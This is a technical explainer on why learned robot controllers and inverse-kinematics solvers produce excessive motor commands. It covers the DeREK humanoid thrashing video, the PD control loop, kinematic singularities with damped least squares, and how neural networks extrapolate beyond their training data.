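# Out-of-distribution output blow-up in learned robot controllers

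## What output blow-up is and where in the control loop it arises

A learned robot controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers call this function a policy and its command at each time step an action, which specifies joint positions, joint velocities, torques or a motion of the hand. They train policies on recorded demonstrations or simulated practice, and now use them to make humanoids walk and robot arms pick up objects. Output blow-up is an action far larger than any the task requires. It happens when the input is unlike anything in the training data, or when a calculation in the controller is not valid for that input. The excessive value can arise at several points between sensor and motor. A robot can also thrash when the policy's output is not excessive, which makes the causes of real accidents hard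 to identify.

A July 2025 video shows this problem in a humanoid called DeREK, which hangs from a crane and flails its arms and legs until the crane comes down. Cix Liv, who runs the San Francisco robot-fighting company REK, posted the video on X. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) quotes him blaming "human error", and Futurism quotes his longer explanation that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". (A full-body policy commands legs, torso and arms together.) *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) identifies the robot as an H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, while Futurism identified it as the smaller G1. Ngo adds that nobody has independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a stunt.

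No log of DeREK's sensor readings, network outputs or motor torques is public. The explanation comes from the operator, and Unitree did not reply when Fox News asked for comment. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* describes a confused balance system and a feedback loop, but the outlet inferred this from Liv's one sentence.

A different video, which spread in May 2025, is often confused with this one. It shows what appears to be another H1, hanging from a frame in an unnamed Chinese factory, starting to swing its arms at two engineers. Fox News even placed DeREK in a factory in China. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was hurt and presumes an error in the code, while TechSpot calls the cause unclear. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to an "auto-correction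 system", but its summary is machine-generated and therefore weak evidence.

Liv's account is plausible. The deployment guide for FALCON, a walking and manipulation policy for Unitree and Booster humanoids, lists feet on the ground as a condition for starting the policy. *HAFO* (2025) reports a closer parallel in humanoids hanging from a rope. The baseline policy responded to the rope's normal swing as if the robot were losing its balance, and the emergency motions grew into violent oscillation. The team's own controller, built to cope with strong outside forces, started from the same suspended state and soon settled. So suspension alone can set off thrashing in a policy that has not learned to handle it, though this doesn't establish that it did so in DeREK's case. The robot maker AgiBot, in its *Risk Warning and Safety Precautions for Motion Control Development*, recommends a suspension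 frame as protection against "severe abnormal movements" from custom policies, but the frame can also put the robot in a state missing from its training.

### Unfamiliar inputs and degenerate inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the policy's training data, though Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition. Some work compares whole populations of data, such as day images in training and night images in use. Other work takes one trained function and looks for the inputs on which its outputs can be trusted. On that second view, a rare input can cause trouble even when the world has not changed since training, because the finite training set held too few like it.

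Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs don't always make a controller fail. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024), a human operator took over the arms of an H1 robot while the policy kept controlling the rest of the body. The paper describes this as out-of-distribution for the policy, but the robot kept its balance as its arms waved about.

A degenerate input is one that makes a calculation in the controller meaningless or imprecise, such as a constant signal, a zero-length vector or a missing value. It may well be OOD too, but the error can start in ordinary arithmetic before the network runs. Classical controllers have a similar problem at kinematic singularities, configurations in which the hand cannot move in some direction and the usual formula gives infinite joint speeds.

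### One control step from sensor to motor

The path of a command runs as follows:

sensors → normaliser → network → rescaling to physical units → action limits → low-level controller → motor → movement of the robot → sensors

*Deploying RL Policy Example*, from FFTAI, the maker of the GR-2 humanoid, contains the code for a complete step of the control loop, which runs 50 times a second. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error.)

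The control loop begins with the sensors. An inertial measurement unit supplies the body's rate of rotation and its orientation, which is given as a quaternion, four numbers that encode a rotation. Encoders supply the position and velocity of each joint. No input measures foot contact, so the network has only indirect signs that the robot is hanging in the air. A fault at this stage can be as simple as a wrong unit of measurement or a dead sensor. For example, FFTAI's code uses the quaternion to calculate the direction of gravity relative to the body. If a dead inertial measurement unit returned four zeros for the orientation, the formula would reverse the gravity vector. The network would then receive the gravity reading of an upside-down robot, with values of normal size.

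Next, the normaliser rescales the readings to the range the network was trained on, usually as (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation in the training data. If a signal hardly varied in training, σ is tiny, and a small disturbance becomes a huge network input. With σ = 0.001, a shift of 0.05 in the reading changes the input by 50. FFTAI's example avoids this problem with fixed rules that subtract a default posture from the joint positions and multiply the joint velocities by 0.1.

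The network in this example receives 48 numbers per step: three velocity commands from a joystick, three rates of rotation, three components of gravity, and a position, a velocity and the previous action for each of 13 joints. The code stacks the last five steps into 240 inputs, and the network returns 13 actions. Training fits the network only where there was data. Elsewhere its output may level off or keep growing, depending on how the network is built. Because the previous actions are among the inputs, an odd action also changes what the network receives at the next step.

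Rescaling then converts the network's numbers into joint angles. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers* documents a G1 configuration in which the target angle is the action times 2.0, plus a default angle. Each unit of excess in the network's output therefore shifts the target by two radians, about 115 degrees. A scale factor copied from the wrong configuration would mis-scale every action, including those on familiar inputs.

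The action limits, if there are any, come next. FFTAI's code clips each action, but the bounds are generous, at one radian beyond the nominal range on either side. UniLabSim's design places further checks between the policy and the motor driver, including one for NaN (not-a-number) values.

The low-level controller turns the surviving target into torque. The usual choice is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) writes in a form equivalent to

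τ = Kp (q_target − q) − Kd v

where τ is the torque, q the joint's present position and v its velocity. Kp acts like the stiffness of a spring between the joint and its target, and Kd like a damper. The G1 in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) runs its policy at 50 Hz and its PD controller at 500 Hz, so each action stands for about ten motor updates. Its knee has a Kp of 300. A target 0.1 radian from where the knee is now asks for 30 newton-metres, and a target one radian away asks for 300, although both targets may lie well inside the joint's range. A limit on the target is therefore not a limit on the torque.

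Badly chosen PD settings are a separate source of faults. Engineers at Menlo traced growing oscillation in a real pair of robot legs to both joint readings in the wrong order and a controller with too little damping. The legs kept misbehaving until the engineers fixed both problems.

The motor is the last stage, and its torque is physically limited. According to New Atlas, the H1's joint motors have a peak torque of 360 newton-metres. FFTAI's generous clip still allows a target 3.36 radians from the default on one leg joint with a Kp of 180, which produces a command of about 600 newton-metres from rest in the default posture. A motor with the H1's limit would deliver only 360, whether the command was 600 or 6,000. Raising the command further above the limit does no extra harm at that instant, but the motor is already at full strength.

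### Large, steep and wrong outputs

Three failures look much alike on video and need different remedies. Two more terms help to keep them apart. The gain of a function between two inputs is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the change in its input:

gain = |f(x′) − f(x)| / |x′ − x|

The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest gain the function has anywhere on a given set of inputs. (Kp is a gain in just this sense, from position error to torque.)

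Output blow-up can occur even when a policy's gain is small. Suppose a policy for one joint computes f(x) = 0.5x, so its gain is 0.5 everywhere, and its training inputs lay between −1 and 1. On those inputs, its output never exceeds 0.5 radian. If a broken sensor reports x = 40, the policy outputs 20 radians, more than three full turns. By the definition of L, |f(x)| can be as large as |f(x₀)| + L|x − x₀|, where x₀ is some familiar input, so a modest L guarantees a small output only while x stays near x₀.

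Another policy has a steep output near zero tilt. It commands −0.4 radian when the body tilts by −0.001 radian and +0.4 when it tilts by +0.001. Both actions are normal in size, but the gain between them is 0.8/0.002 = 400, so sensor noise around zero tilt is enough to flip the target at every step. With a knee Kp of 300, each flip changes the requested torque by 240 newton-metres. Whether the flipping dies out or reinforces itself depends on the rest of the loop.

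An output can be within bounds and still be wrong for the robot's state. For example, a walking policy might smoothly bend a knee by 0.3 radian while that leg carries the robot's weight and has to stay straight. The robot would fall, and no check on the size or steepness of the action would catch the error. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, by Chekuri, Mohammed and colleagues, shows how an ordinary-looking input can cause this. Their deployment code passed the six numbers for the desired heading to the network in a different order from the training code. The team's comparison tests kept passing because the values and their overall magnitude were correct. In simulation, the robot collapsed within 3.8 seconds. With the order corrected, the same network walked to the end of the clip without retraining. The report is self-published and this test was run only in simulation, but the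 before-and-after comparison is clean because only the order changed.

Nobody outside REK can tell which of these happened with DeREK. Enormous joint targets, modest targets that flip from side to side, and a smooth stepping motion that depends on a missing floor would all look like thrashing. The HAFO experiment suggests that ordinary balance corrections in the wrong setting may be enough to produce it.

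"Far larger than the task calls for" also needs a measurable definition. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) sets an explicit threshold above which a torque or a joint displacement counts as excessive, and weighs brief peaks against prolonged violations. In the same study, an earlier method that ignored torque and control limits got the simulated humanoid up about as often as the new one, but the motion was very fast and the robot kept jumping afterwards. Those actions were excessive even though the inputs resembled the training data, because training had never penalised them, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged them.

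### How the type of action changes the harm

The same numerical excess does different things to a motor depending on what the number stands for.

When a policy outputs an extreme joint-position target, the PD controller pulls the joint toward it like a spring. The pull is strongest at the start and weakens as the joint approaches the target, while the damping term resists speed. If the next target is reasonable, the controller soon pulls the joint back. If the target stays beyond the joint's mechanical stop, the motor keeps pressing against the stop.

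An extreme velocity command sets no position at which the joint stops. At 10 radians per second, the joint moves a full radian every tenth of a second for as long as the command stands. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), a comparison of 13 types of action, found that velocity actions produce high contact forces more easily than position actions do, but that joint-velocity policies transferred best from simulation to the real arm. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result on a Franka Panda arm, where joint velocity gave the smoothest motion and a 100% success rate at picking up a block. Small position steps, sent through a tuned controller that lets the joints yield, made collisions softer. Both studies tested policies on the tasks they had trained for, so they are good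 evidence about everyday operation but little evidence about an extreme action on an unfamiliar input.

A torque action goes to the motor with no position or velocity controller in between. The torque accelerates the joint, and the added speed remains until a later action, friction or a collision removes it. On a limb with a moment of inertia of 0.5 kg·m², an unwanted 50 newton-metres adds 2 radians per second of speed in a single 20-millisecond step. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that torque policies have to run at a higher rate to match position control. At a higher rate, each bad action lasts for less time, but there is also less time to check it.

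Torque actions are not necessarily more dangerous than position actions. *SATA* (2025), which trains legged robots on direct torques and gradually raises the torque limit during training, argues that torque-based policies yield better on contact than position-based ones. Torque actions also make it easier to limit damage, because clipping the action directly caps the commanded torque, whereas the torque produced by a clipped position action still depends on Kp and the joint's current position.

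## Singularities in classical kinematic control

A robot arm can receive extremely high joint-speed commands even without a neural network. Many controllers, including those that carry out a policy's hand-motion actions, calculate the joint velocities needed to produce a desired hand velocity. This is a form of inverse kinematics (IK), the calculation of joint positions or velocities that give a desired hand pose or velocity. As the arm approaches a kinematic singularity, the calculated speeds grow without limit. Singularities follow from the arm's geometry, so engineers can work out beforehand where they lie and how quickly the speeds rise around them.

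### From hand velocity to joint velocity

Write q for the joint angles and x = f(q) for the position of the hand. Differentiating with respect to time gives

v = J(q) q̇

where v is the velocity of the hand, q̇ the joint velocities and J the Jacobian. Each column of J is the velocity the hand would have if one joint turned at 1 radian per second and the others stood still. If J is square and has full rank, the controller can solve for the joints:

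q̇ = J⁻¹ v

An arm with more joints than the task needs can produce the same end-effector velocity with infinitely many combinations of joint velocities. Controllers often use the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian J, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, which gives the combination with the smallest overall joint speed.

Take a flat arm with two links, each 1 metre long, with shoulder angle q₁ and elbow angle q₂ (zero when the arm is straight). The hand is at x = cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂) and y = sin q₁ + sin(q₁ + q₂). The first column of J is therefore (−sin q₁ − sin(q₁ + q₂), cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂)) and the second is (−sin(q₁ + q₂), cos(q₁ + q₂)). Multiplying out the determinant leaves

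det J = sin q₂

which is zero when the arm is straight or folded back on itself, whatever the shoulder angle.

If the upper link points along the x axis and the hand moves back toward the shoulder at 0.1 m/s, the inverse gives an elbow rate of 0.1 (1 + cos q₂)/sin q₂. The rate is 0.39 rad/s at an elbow angle of 0.5 radian, 2.0 rad/s at 0.1 and 20 rad/s at 0.01. The shoulder has to turn the other way at about half the speed. On a nearly straight arm, bending the elbow swings the hand sideways and hardly shortens the arm, so a small retraction takes a lot of bending. *Singularity Low-Sensitive Motion Resolution of Articulated Robot Arms* (Nakamura and Hanafusa, 1984) describes the same growth for articulated arms in general.

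Only one direction of hand motion requires high joint speeds. Moving the hand sideways at 0.1 m/s, at right angles to the upper link, takes 0.1 rad/s from each joint, in opposite directions, at all of those elbow angles.

The figure of 20 rad/s is also only an instantaneous rate. If the hand moved at a steady 0.1 m/s, the elbow would have bent to about 0.064 radian after 10 milliseconds, and the required rate would have fallen to about 3 rad/s. But a controller that updates every 10 milliseconds and holds the initial 20 rad/s would bend the elbow by 0.2 radian and pull the hand in by 11 mm instead of 1 mm. J describes the arm at only one configuration, and near full stretch it becomes inaccurate within a single step. Deo and Walker (1995), in *Overview of Damped Least-Squares Methods for Inverse Kinematics of Robot Manipulators*, warn that this linear model may be poor at the boundary of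 the workspace.

### Singular values and warning signals

The singular value decomposition separates the easy directions from the hard ones. It writes the Jacobian as

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern of joint velocities of unit size, each uᵢ is a direction of hand motion, and the singular value σᵢ is the hand speed that the pattern produces. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the directions. The inverse just runs each pair backwards:

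J⁻¹ = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/σ₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + …

The gain from hand velocity to joint velocity along uᵢ is therefore 1/σᵢ. With the elbow at 0.01 radian, the two-link arm has singular values of about 2.24 and 0.0045. Moving the hand at 0.1 m/s in the weak direction requires a joint velocity with a norm of 0.1/0.0045, or about 22 rad/s, with the elbow turning at about 20 rad/s and the shoulder at about 10 rad/s.

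Two measures indicate how close an arm is to a singularity. The condition number, κ = σ_max/σ_min, is the ratio of the Jacobian's largest singular value to its smallest, and it goes to infinity at a singularity. Manipulability, which Yoshikawa proposed in 1985, is the product of the singular values, w = √det(JJᵀ), and it goes to zero at a singularity. For the two-link arm, w = |sin q₂|.

Neither the manipulability w nor the condition number κ has a single danger threshold that applies to every robot and task. Doubling the length of both links of a two-link arm quadruples w at the same joint angles and leaves κ unchanged, so a threshold on w must be set for each robot. When the task includes orientation, J mixes metres with radians, and even κ depends on the choice of units.

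Industrial arms can become singular well inside their workspace. *Review of the Damped Least-Squares Inverse Kinematics with Experiments* (Chiaverini, Siciliano and Egeland, 1994) reports experiments on the ABB IRb 2000, an arm with six rotating joints. The arm has a shoulder singularity when the centre of the wrist lies on the axis of the first joint, because turning that joint then no longer moves the wrist centre. It has a wrist singularity when the fifth joint is at zero and the axes of the fourth and sixth line up, so that two joints produce the same rotation. The wrist singularity is hard to foresee when planning a path for the hand, since it depends on the joint angles and can occur partway along a straight line.

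### Damped least squares

Damped least squares (DLS) accepts some error in the hand's motion in return for moderate joint speeds. Deo and Walker credit it to two independent papers of 1986, one by Wampler and one by Nakamura and Hanafusa, who called their version the singularity-robust inverse. The method chooses the joint velocities that minimise

‖J q̇ − v‖² + λ²‖q̇‖²

The first term is the error in the hand's velocity. The second penalises joint speed, and the damping factor λ sets how much that penalty counts. Setting the derivative with respect to q̇ to zero gives

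(JᵀJ + λ²I) q̇ = Jᵀv

For any λ above zero the matrix on the left has an inverse, even at a singularity, because the added term keeps every eigenvalue at λ² or more. Buss (2009), in *Introduction to Inverse Kinematics with Jacobian Transpose, Pseudoinverse and Damped Least Squares*, substitutes the singular value decomposition and finds that the gain along each direction changes from 1/σ to

σ/(σ² + λ²)

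When σ is much larger than λ, the gain is almost 1/σ and the damping has little effect. The derivative with respect to σ is (λ² − σ²)/(σ² + λ²)², so the gain peaks at σ = λ, where it equals 1/(2λ). Closer to the singularity, the gain falls, reaching zero at the singularity.

The hand pays for this in lost motion. Along each direction it reaches only σ²/(σ² + λ²) of the commanded velocity and misses the remaining λ²/(σ² + λ²). For the two-link arm, with the same pull of 100 mm/s toward the shoulder and λ = 0.04, the figures are:

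| Elbow angle (rad) | Condition number | Elbow rate, exact inverse (rad/s) | Elbow rate, DLS (rad/s) | Hand speed along the command, DLS (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

At 0.01 radian DLS has removed the danger by nearly stopping the hand. (Deo and Walker write λ where the other papers write λ², so the same setting would appear as 0.0016 in their formulas.)

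A constant λ is a poor compromise. If it is large enough to protect the joints near a singularity, it also causes errors in places where an exact solution would have been harmless. Nakamura and Hanafusa therefore applied no damping while the manipulability stayed above a threshold, and raised it steadily below. Chiaverini and colleagues used an estimate of the smallest singular value instead. In the notation used here, their rule is

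λ² = (1 − (σ_min/ε)²) λ_max² when σ_min < ε, and zero otherwise

where ε sets the size of the damped region. Their experiments used 0.04 for both ε and λ_max. With those values the gain in the weakest direction inside the region simplifies to σ_min/0.0016. It runs in a straight line from 25 at the border to zero at the singularity. A constant λ of 0.04 would have held the peak to 12.5, so the rule allows twice the gain in exchange for exact tracking everywhere outside the region.

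Another rule bases the damping on the joints' speed limit. *Safety-related Tasks within the Set-Based Task-Priority Inverse Kinematics Framework* (Di Lillo, Arrichiello and colleagues, 2019) divides the size of the task error by the maximum joint speed to get a threshold σ*, and damping starts when σ_min drops below it. When σ_min is between σ*/2 and σ*, λ² is set to σ_min(σ* − σ_min), which makes the gain exactly 1/σ*. When σ_min is below σ*/2, λ is held at σ*/2, so the gain never exceeds 1/σ*. The overall joint speed therefore stays within the maximum if the velocity command is no larger than the task error.

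Deo and Walker prefer to solve for the smallest λ that keeps the overall joint speed within a chosen limit. This takes two or three iterations per step in their simulations, and it applies no damping when the exact solution is already slow enough. Rules based on the Jacobian alone apply damping near a singularity even when the command points entirely in an easy direction, as in the sideways motion of the two-link arm. *Selectively Damped Least Squares for Inverse Kinematics* (Buss and Kim, 2004) instead adjusts the damping separately for each singular direction.

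### What damping did on an industrial arm

In their first experiment on the ABB arm, Chiaverini and colleagues moved the hand in a straight line through the wrist singularity at about 0.5 m/s. Joint speeds peaked at about 2 rad/s, well within the joints' limits, but at the end of the 1.5-second motion the hand was 55 mm from its target and its orientation was off by 0.06 radian. When the team weighted position more heavily than orientation, the position error fell to 2.5 mm and the orientation error doubled to 0.12 radian. This trade-off suits jobs such as spot welding, where the tool's angle about its own axis doesn't matter.

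Feedback can recover the lost motion by adding a correction proportional to the remaining error. In the experiment, it brought the error to zero once the arm had left the singular region, but in the process joints 4 and 6 hit their speed limits of 5 rad/s in opposite directions, and each ended up turned by half a revolution. DLS bounds the gain, but joint speed is the gain times the command, so a large correction can still make the joints move fast. With the feedback setting used, an error of 55 mm would add 0.66 m/s to the command, more than the planned speed of the hand. The team concluded that the correction should be turned off inside the singular region and restored gradually outside it.

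A second experiment shows how much varied damping depends on its estimate of how close the arm is to a singularity. The path passed near both the shoulder and the wrist singularity, and the two smallest singular values swapped order on the way. An estimator that followed only one of them stayed with the wrong one and missed the wrist singularity, so the damping stayed low and joint 1 reached its limit of 2 rad/s. With an estimator that followed both, no joint exceeded 1.2 rad/s. The tests covered only a few paths on one arm, but they used real hardware, and the comparison changed only the estimator.

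Buss found a related problem in simulated figures for computer animation, whose targets moved in and out of reach. He first tuned the damping constant λ to minimize average tracking error, but the figures then shook badly. The shaking became rare only after he raised λ further, which reduced accuracy. Shortening the distance to a distant target before each step let him use less damping. Finally, he recommends capping the change in joint angle at every update, whichever method computes it.

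### Conflicting tasks and awkward coordinates

Some singularities come from the way engineers have set the problem up, and can appear while the arm itself has full freedom of movement.

An algorithmic singularity arises when a controller combines tasks that the arm could carry out separately but not together. Suppose the two-link arm has to control the height of its hand and the orientation of its forearm. The Jacobian for this pair has the rows (cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂), cos(q₁ + q₂)) and (1, 1), and its determinant is cos q₁, so it is singular whenever the upper link points straight up. This can happen even when the elbow is at a right angle, where the condition number for moving the hand is only 2.6. With the forearm's orientation fixed, the hand can rise only as fast as the elbow joint does, and the elbow joint has no vertical velocity at the top of its circle. When the upper link is 0.01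 radian from vertical, raising the hand at 0.1 m/s requires each joint to turn at 10 rad/s.

Damping the combined Jacobian keeps the speeds down, but Deo and Walker point out that it can also disturb the main task even when the arm could do that task exactly. One remedy is to give the secondary task a much smaller weight, so that it absorbs most of the error. Di Lillo and colleagues instead rank the tasks and filter out any part of a lower task's joint motion that would disturb a higher one. In their experiment with a seven-joint Jaco² arm, staying 35 cm away from obstacles ranked above reaching the target. When a person stepped in, the arm stopped, as it should have, and its position error stayed high for about 20 seconds until the person stepped back.

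Angle coordinates cause a different kind of singularity. If a controller describes orientation by yaw, pitch and roll, applied in that order, calculating the yaw rate requires dividing by the cosine of the pitch angle. At a pitch of 90 degrees, the yaw and roll axes coincide and the formula breaks down, which is known as gimbal lock. When the pitch is 0.01 radian short of 90 degrees, an ordinary rotation of 0.1 rad/s can require a yaw rate of 10 rad/s. The object can still rotate freely in every direction. Using a quaternion or a rotation matrix removes the problem, and Chiaverini and colleagues calculated their orientation error from rotation matrices. Changing coordinates cannot remove the wrist singularity of their arm, because the axes that line up there are those of physical joints.

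### Joint limits as hard constraints

DLS discourages high joint speeds by attaching a cost to them. A quadratic program can forbid them. At each step it minimises

‖J q̇ − v‖² subject to |q̇ᵢ| ≤ v_max for every joint i

and it can include limits on joint position in the same way. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee (2026), in *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*, a survey that also covers learned IK solvers, add the requirement that manipulability stay above a minimum. In their account the program enforces all these constraints exactly. That is true of the speed limits, which are linear in q̇. Manipulability is a curved function of the joint angles, and the program uses a straight-line approximation to it, so the robot can still slip somewhat below the minimum. It is also possible for the constraints to contradict one another, in which case the program has no solution and the controller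 needs some other command to send.

On the two-link arm with the elbow at 0.01 radian and a limit of 2 rad/s per joint, the program turns the elbow at 2 rad/s and the shoulder at about 1 rad/s the other way. The hand retracts at about 10 mm/s. That is a tenth of the commanded speed, but eight times the speed DLS reached in the table, because the program runs the elbow at its limit.

Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee give rates of 100 to 500 Hz for solvers that handle several ranks of constraints, and the arm used by Di Lillo and colleagues ran at 100 Hz. Di Lillo and colleagues still call sequences of quadratic programs heavy and slow, but these rates make the usual objection, that they take too much computation, much weaker for arms of that size.

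### Starting from a singularity

All these methods deal with an arm near a singularity, but an arm that starts exactly at one may not move at all. The pseudoinverse treats the inverse of a zero singular value as zero, so the gain in the weak direction jumps from very large to zero at the singularity. With DLS, the gain falls to zero smoothly. If the two-link arm is perfectly straight and the command is to pull the hand toward the shoulder, both methods return zero joint velocity, and they keep doing so at every later step because nothing has changed. Buss notes that rounding errors make an exact singularity rare in practice, but a fully stretched arm is a natural starting pose.

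Müller (2024), in *Analytically Informed Inverse Kinematics Solution at Singularities*, calls this lock-up and demonstrates it in a calculation for the Kuka iiwa, a seven-joint arm, stretched straight up. The hand has to move 10 mm sideways and 10 mm down, in a plane where the joints can't produce any motion at that instant. The Jacobian has rank 3 instead of the usual 6. After 15 iterations of damped least squares (DLS), the error was the same as at the start.

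His method first moves the arm slightly off the singularity, in a direction worked out from the geometry of the singular configurations around it. The stretched iiwa stays singular as long as joint 4 is at zero or joints 2 and 6 are both at zero. Turning joints 1, 3, 5 and 7 therefore can't move it off the singularity, so the method turns only joints 2, 4 and 6, by 0.001 radian each. It then switches to the ordinary pseudoinverse, which converges on the target.

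Random nudges are simpler, and Müller compared 20 of them. DLS with λ² = 10⁻⁴ converged from all 20 starting points, but slowly. Weaker damping was faster but less reliable, and the undamped pseudoinverse failed to converge in the case he tried. A random nudge with enough damping therefore gets the arm out of the singularity. A calculated nudge makes the escape faster and its direction predictable, but it needs a separate geometric analysis for each type of robot. In a second test, where the target required a more general motion, DLS converged without a nudge.

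Moving quickly to the joint angles a solver finds can still be unsafe. To retract its hand by 10 mm from the straight position, the two-link arm must bend its elbow by 0.2 radian, whichever solver is used. Müller's scheme divides the change in joint angle by the sampling time to get the velocity command. With a 10-millisecond step, the command would be 20 rad/s, so the arm still needs a separate limit on joint speed.

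## How a network's output behaves far from its training data

A neural network's output far from its training data depends largely on the kind of layers in the network, whereas an arm's joint speeds near a singularity follow from geometry. Some networks' outputs grow linearly as the input moves away from the data, and others level off. The outputs of networks that take images often drift toward a constant.

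### Straight lines beyond the data

A simple network alternates between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants called biases. Each unit then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

For any input, each ReLU in the network is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so its output changes linearly with its input. The output bends only where a unit switches. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, and each pattern holds on a convex region of inputs, which a straight path can pass through only once. A straight path outward therefore meets a finite number of bends, and after the last one the output follows a straight line. Unless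 the slope of that line is zero, the output grows without limit.

Take a function of one input, with training data between −1 and 1:

f(x) = −1.5x + 4·max(0, x − 0.9)

A ReLU network can compute f(x) = −1.5x + 4·max(0, x − 0.9), producing the first term as 1.5·max(0, −x) − 1.5·max(0, x). Suppose x is a robot's tilt in rescaled units and f(x) is the correction, which should have the opposite sign to the tilt. It does on the training data, where f(−1) = 1.5, f(0.9) = −1.35 and f(1) = −1.1. But above x = 0.9 the function equals 2.5x − 3.6, which is positive beyond x = 1.44. At x = 10 the correction is 21.4, about 14 times the largest in training, and it pushes the robot further in the direction it is already falling. Clipping the output to ±1.5 would limit its size but leave the sign wrong. At x = −10 the correction is 15, which has the right sign but is ten times the largest in training.

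If the intended response was −1.5x throughout, the bend would be hard to detect from the training error. It affects only training inputs between 0.9 and 1, a twentieth of the interval, and adds about 0.0027 to the mean squared error on evenly spread data. The function isn't steep, since its gain never exceeds 2.5, but at x = 10 its output is off by 36.4.

Researchers had known for some years that ReLU networks have finitely many straight pieces, but not how far from the training data the last piece starts. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that it tends to start close to the data. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks outside the training range, and the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case. The pattern held across different depths, widths and training settings. They also proved a version of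 this result for two-layer ReLU networks of infinite width. At a distance t from the origin along any direction, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. With d inputs, 2d carefully chosen examples are enough in theory. When the team held one input constant during training or restricted it to one sign, the networks extrapolated linear functions badly. Robot data can easily have both gaps. Training only on level ground keeps the ground slope almost constant, and training only on forward walking leaves out negative speed commands.

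GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, approach it for large inputs and so produce the same kind of growth. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so if the last hidden layer uses tanh, the output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of the final weights and bias. A bounded output can still be wrong. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated well when the target was a tanh function and poorly on the other targets.

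### What one layer norm changes

A layer norm rescales the values inside a network. If a layer produces the values z₁ to z_m for some input, the layer norm replaces each of them with

z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those m values. The formula looks like the normaliser's, but the normaliser uses fixed statistics from the training data, while a layer norm calculates new ones for every input. Doubling all the z values therefore doubles a normaliser's output (apart from the offset) and leaves a layer norm's output unchanged.

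Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer norm changes how very wide networks extrapolate. Their opening example is a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and receives pixels brighter than any in its training data.

The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs x and x′ through the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

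Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ moves the output at x. In an infinitely wide network it stays the same throughout training. For such a network, trained to convergence on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the output averaged over random starting weights is

E[f(x)] = α₁Θ(x, x₁) + α₂Θ(x, x₂) + …

with coefficients α that make the formula match every training target. What the network does far away then depends on how fast the kernel grows with x.

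Theorem 3.1 covers fully connected networks without a layer norm that use ReLU or a similar activation. In these networks, the kernel grows with the size of the input x, in direct proportion for ReLU. If all the training inputs lie within 90 degrees of one another, as seen from the origin, and at least one target is not zero, then the growing terms fail to cancel in some direction and the average output has no upper limit. The theorem proves only that some finite dataset produces this result, not that every dataset does.

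Normalising the training inputs so that they average to zero doesn't always prevent unlimited growth. It does mean that the inputs can't all lie within 90 degrees of one another, because their dot products with any one of them add up to zero. But the 90-degree condition is only one way to get unlimited growth. The 2d examples of Xu and colleagues come in opposite pairs, so they average to zero, and a network trained on them reproduces a linear function that grows without limit.

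With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) stays below some constant C for every input. The layers after the layer norm receive values of a fixed overall size. For the layers before it, two effects cancel: a larger input makes their gradients larger, but the layer norm divides those gradients by σ, which grows at the same rate. Theorem 3.3 draws the consequence that the average output is bounded for any training set and any input. The bound works out as

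|E[f(x)]| ≤ max|y| · √(Cn/λ_min)

where y runs over the training targets, n is the number of training examples and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between them.

The paper prints a different formula, n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min), which can't be right. With one training example and a target of 1,000, the trained network outputs 1,000 at that example, but the printed bound can be as low as 32. Correcting the algebra error still gives a finite bound, so the theorem's conclusion holds.

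The bound can still be too large to be useful. With C = 1, targets no larger than 1, 10,000 examples and λ_min = 0.01, it is 1,000. Two nearly identical training inputs push λ_min toward zero, and a robot that records its sensors 50 times a second collects many such pairs. Ziomek and colleagues note that the bound is for the worst case and that typical outputs may be far smaller.

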